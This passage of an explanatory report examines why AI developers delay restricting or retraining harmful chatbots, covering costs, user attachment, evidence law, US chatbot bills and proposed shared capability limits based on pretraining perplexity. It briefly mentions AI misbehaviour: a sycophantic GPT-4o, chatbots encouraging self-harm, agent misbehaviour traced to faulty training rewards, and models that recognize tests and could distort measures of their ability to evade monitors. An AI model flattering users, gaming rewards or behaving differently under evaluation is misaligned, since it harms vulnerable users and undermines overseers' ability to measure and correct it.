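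The more revenue a harmful feature earns, the more reason a developer has to repair it, but also to leave it on until the repair is ready. In the second example, the ban costs more than the $20 million the company would lose by doing nothing, so the company saves money by leaving the feature on in the meantime.

These sums include only the harm that the company pays for. If lawsuits and fines covered a quarter of the $20 million, doing nothing would cost the company $5 million, less than either the ban or retraining, even for the low-revenue group. Grok posed roughly this problem, because most of its victims were not its customers and couldn't protect themselves by leaving.

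### Why developers put off restrictions

O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons a developer might restrict a model too late or not at all, some of which concern its customers. Withdrawing a model can break the products that other companies have built on it, which damages the developer's reputation. Smaller changes can also break products. For example, if a developer lowers the limit on prompt length, every prompt over the new limit fails. The developer also loses income during an outage, and customers who switch to a competitor may not return.

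Individual users can be just as dependent on a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users who had grown attached to the old model protested. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. OpenAI had not withdrawn the model for safety reasons, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how users would react to a safety withdrawal. But OpenAI had found GPT-4o too flattering that spring, and the protests suggest that withdrawing it for safety reasons would have been unpopular with the users most attached to it.

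Restricting a model can also improve a company's reputation, as when OpenAI won some praise for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. The reputational risk is probably greatest when a company withdraws a model people already use, since few people miss one they have never tried.

There is little financial evidence because companies seldom publish what a restriction cost them. OpenAI says its September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it gave no figure. It said this while arguing for rules that would bind its rivals too, so it had a reason to stress the cost. Character.AI's more detailed finances suggest that its ban on teenagers' chats was a minor cause of its bankruptcy.

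Restricting a model also carries legal risk if the developer's contracts don't reserve the right to withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend clear terms, a fallback such as an earlier model, and service credits for customers who lose access. They caution that contracts can determine who pays for a failure but don't prevent it, because a customer may have no working backup. The prominent lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 mostly came from people who said an AI system had hurt them, not from businesses that had lost access to one. For now, legal risk seems to push developers toward restriction more than away from it.

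When a cautious company restricts a system, it loses customers to less cautious rivals, at least until a serious incident. Open-weight models may also catch up with the restricted system, which makes the restriction less useful over time.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The conditions included first confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Even so, the clause allows the least careful developer to influence OpenAI's safety requirements.

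Competition doesn't always prevent restraint. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them safer, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). It had no agreement that other developers would wait.

Competition also discourages companies from publishing evidence about their models. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on the company's pretraining in November, he wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify releasing the figures. Worry about informing competitors may also help explain why companies rarely publish test results from before and after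 a repair.

### What users lose

Whether a ban reduces harm overall depends on how many of the excluded users move to another product and how dangerous that product is. Suppose 60% of excluded teenagers move to another companion app. If it is equally harmful, the ban prevents only 40% of the harm to the excluded group. If it is twice as harmful, the total rises by 20%:

harm after the ban = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the original harm

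In general, a ban helps the excluded group only if the share who move to another service, multiplied by that service's danger relative to the original, is less than one. Neither number is known for Character.AI's teenage users. The company has no reason to measure them, since it doesn't bear the consequences of harm on another app.

Better evidence comes from pornography sites, which many US states now require to verify visitors' ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) compared Google searches in states with and without such laws. After a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by nearly half. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. The data includes searches by adults as well as minors and doesn't measure visits.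 People may also be more loyal to a companion chatbot than to a video site. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that excluded users just stop.

Age assurance also reduces privacy, and much of that loss falls on adults. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had attacked an outside company that handled its customer support and may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Discord had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Character.AI and ChatGPT collect fewer documents because they estimate most users' ages from behavior, but this requires analyzing how everyone uses the product.

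*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that lawmakers are copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But ChatGPT's parental alerts often failed in testing, and many parents never turn such controls on.

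Users who stay after a restriction may also lose something they value. Replika is a companion app whose users build a long relationship with a single character. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors among other concerns. At about the same time, Replika removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, including adults who had paid for it.

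Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher unrelated to the Character.AI case, studied the reaction with three colleagues in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They ran experiments and analyzed Reddit posts from around the time of the change. Many users felt their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn it and value the new version less. In another part of the study, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

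The people who posted on Reddit were probably among the most attached users, and the study did not follow users long enough to show how many recovered. The study is still good evidence that removing one feature can feel like losing a relationship. In late March, Replika restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February 1. Users who badly missed the feature and were willing to pay for it gave the company a strong reason to restore it, but not necessarily to make it safer.

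Retraining could cause the same kind of loss. If users grieve because a companion's personality seems different, it makes little difference to them whether the company added a filter or retrained the model. Gradual changes with clear warning would probably help in either case.

### Whether a fix can be used as evidence

A company facing a lawsuit might worry that fixing its product will be used as evidence against it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this risk in US federal courts. If someone later takes a measure that would have made an injury less likely, the injured person can't use that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly to avoid discouraging repairs. Its drafters also reasoned that a later repair is weak proof of earlier fault, because a careful company may improve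 a product after an accident.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 applies equally to restricting a product and retraining it. Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, and Character.AI introduced its separate model for teenagers that December. If his mother's case against the company had gone to trial in federal court, the rule would have barred her lawyers from using the new model to prove that the old one was defective.

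The rule would still have let Garcia's lawyers use evidence of a later measure to contradict a witness or, if Character.AI disputed these points, to prove who controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible. For example, if Character.AI had told the jury that nobody could build a separate model for teenagers, the lawyers could have answered that the company did so within the year.

The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so a child hurt in 2026 could use a restriction from 2025 as evidence of what the company already knew. Courts have disagreed about whether the rule protects the analysis behind a repair, such as an internal report on what went wrong, so a company may feel safer fixing a fault than documenting its reasons for the fix.

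California courts bar evidence of later safety fixes when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability, under which a maker can be responsible for a defective product without having been careless. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court, and their claims include strict liability. OpenAI retrained its model to handle distress several months after his death, so a jury might hear about the retraining.

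The court in *Ault* doubted that allowing evidence of later repairs at trial would discourage companies from making them, because a mass producer that left a known defect in place would risk many more lawsuits. That argument is even stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Rule 407, which limits the use of such evidence, probably affects what a company admits more than whether it acts. It also doesn't control how others, such as customers, investors and journalists, interpret a restriction.

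### Laws that exclude users and laws that regulate behavior

A law can require a company to keep some people away from a product, or to make the product behave acceptably toward them. California mainly took the second approach in SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services.

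SB 243 adds duties toward users the operator knows are minors. By default, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

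The law gives companies a reason to retrain, because a model that handles distress well makes violations less likely and lets the company keep its teenage users. But much of the law concerns procedures and notices, which a company can put in place without showing that they work. The law also discourages companies from looking for minors among their users, because some duties apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor.

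On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill could unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since no developer can show that a language model is incapable of a bad reply. If companies can't meet a standard for how their chatbots treat a group of users, they will exclude that group.

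The GUARD Act would directly ban AI companions for minors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on October 28, 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its own ban. The bill would also require chatbot companies to verify users' ages by more than a stated birthdate, and would create criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

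Congress does not appear to have passed the GUARD Act by early December 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, but they have sponsored more than one, so this may not have been the GUARD Act. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next.

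Other bills regulate chatbots' behavior. In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, and to require parental safeguards, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework for children's safety and privacy on chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

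| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Effect on a company that makes its model safer for minors |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (in force) | Notices, crisis procedures, limits on sexual content | Keeps its teenage users and faces fewer claims |
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | No companion chatbot for children if certain harms are foreseeable | Keeps them only if it can rule those harms out |
| GUARD Act (apparently not passed) | No AI companions for minors; age verification | Still can't offer them a companion |
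| Kim–Husted bill (proposed) | No encouragement of self-harm or romance with children | Keeps them if the model complies |
| Duty of care (proposed) | Reasonable care to prevent harm | Has a better defense if harm occurs |

A legal ban removes the weak incentive for repair that a voluntary ban leaves, because a company can't win back the excluded users by improving its model. This is a real drawback if companion chatbots could become safe for teenagers. If the danger lies in the relationship itself, as Character.AI suggested, there may be nothing to repair and the drawback is small. A legal ban also binds every company it covers, so excluded users can't move from one to another and a new owner can't reverse the policy. The states wanted this kind of protection in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

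A duty of care lets a company choose how to prevent harm. US judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. In the example of the teenage users, if the $20 million covered all the harm, a company that did nothing would breach this duty, because retraining would prevent more harm than it cost. After a ban, retraining would prevent less harm than it cost, so the formula would no longer require it. A duty of care therefore pushes a company to act, but excluding users may be enough to satisfy it.

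In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. With the blocking power, the developer would no longer have the final say over some decisions, such as whether to release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. The override could displace SB 243, depending on the final wording.

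Congress was also divided over children's online safety more generally. The House passed a package of bills in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The committee advanced four measures in all, some of which address AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

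Which products a law covers can matter more than what it requires. McQue (2026) found in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. If a strict rule covered companion apps but not general assistants, teenagers would have a reason to seek companionship from the assistants. Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states, which gives companies many chances to obtain such exemptions.

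### Shared limits among rivals

If competition discourages restriction, developers could agree to restrict together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that leading laboratories adopt common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

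The argument for the proposal applies even if AI is perfectly aligned. As Faisal reported, Altman and Brockman wrote that even then, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this argument, good training could never fully replace limits on what AI can do.

OpenAI suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four each time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 3. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss:

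loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token), and perplexity = e^loss

Lower values of either are better. Pachocki had proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" about a week earlier.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

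| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements.

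Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model much weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter "Z" could still be very capable, but it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training.

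The third objection is that if a safety limit stops laboratories from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models misbehave. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, says Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI also traced part of its agents' misbehavior to faulty rewards in training.

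A loss limit might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading private models behaved the same way, a loss limit could at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the result would necessarily transfer, especially once companies under a limit moved their effort into other kinds of training.

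Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that the cap would be worthwhile but not as good as other proposals. They worry about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods that they aren't allowed to use. If the cap then ended or one company broke it, progress could jump. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

Kaplan would instead track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories. His measures come closer to the dangers that matter, but a model that recognizes tests could distort the first two. The measures would fit with a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that laboratories wait a set number of days before using a newly trained leading model for AI research. The wait would give them time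 to test the model, although Larsen and colleagues note that such delays also build up an overhang.

OpenAI's proposal is weakest on enforcement. Constantin pointed out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the two published curves can't be compared directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve that fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

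If nobody verified compliance, the agreement would not solve the original problem. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have the same reason to cheat as it now has to avoid restricting its systems alone. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what to measure, but both have now published data and said they want common measures. The immediate need is for an outside body that can inspect unreleased models, including those the public will never see, and for other leading developers to accept its findings.
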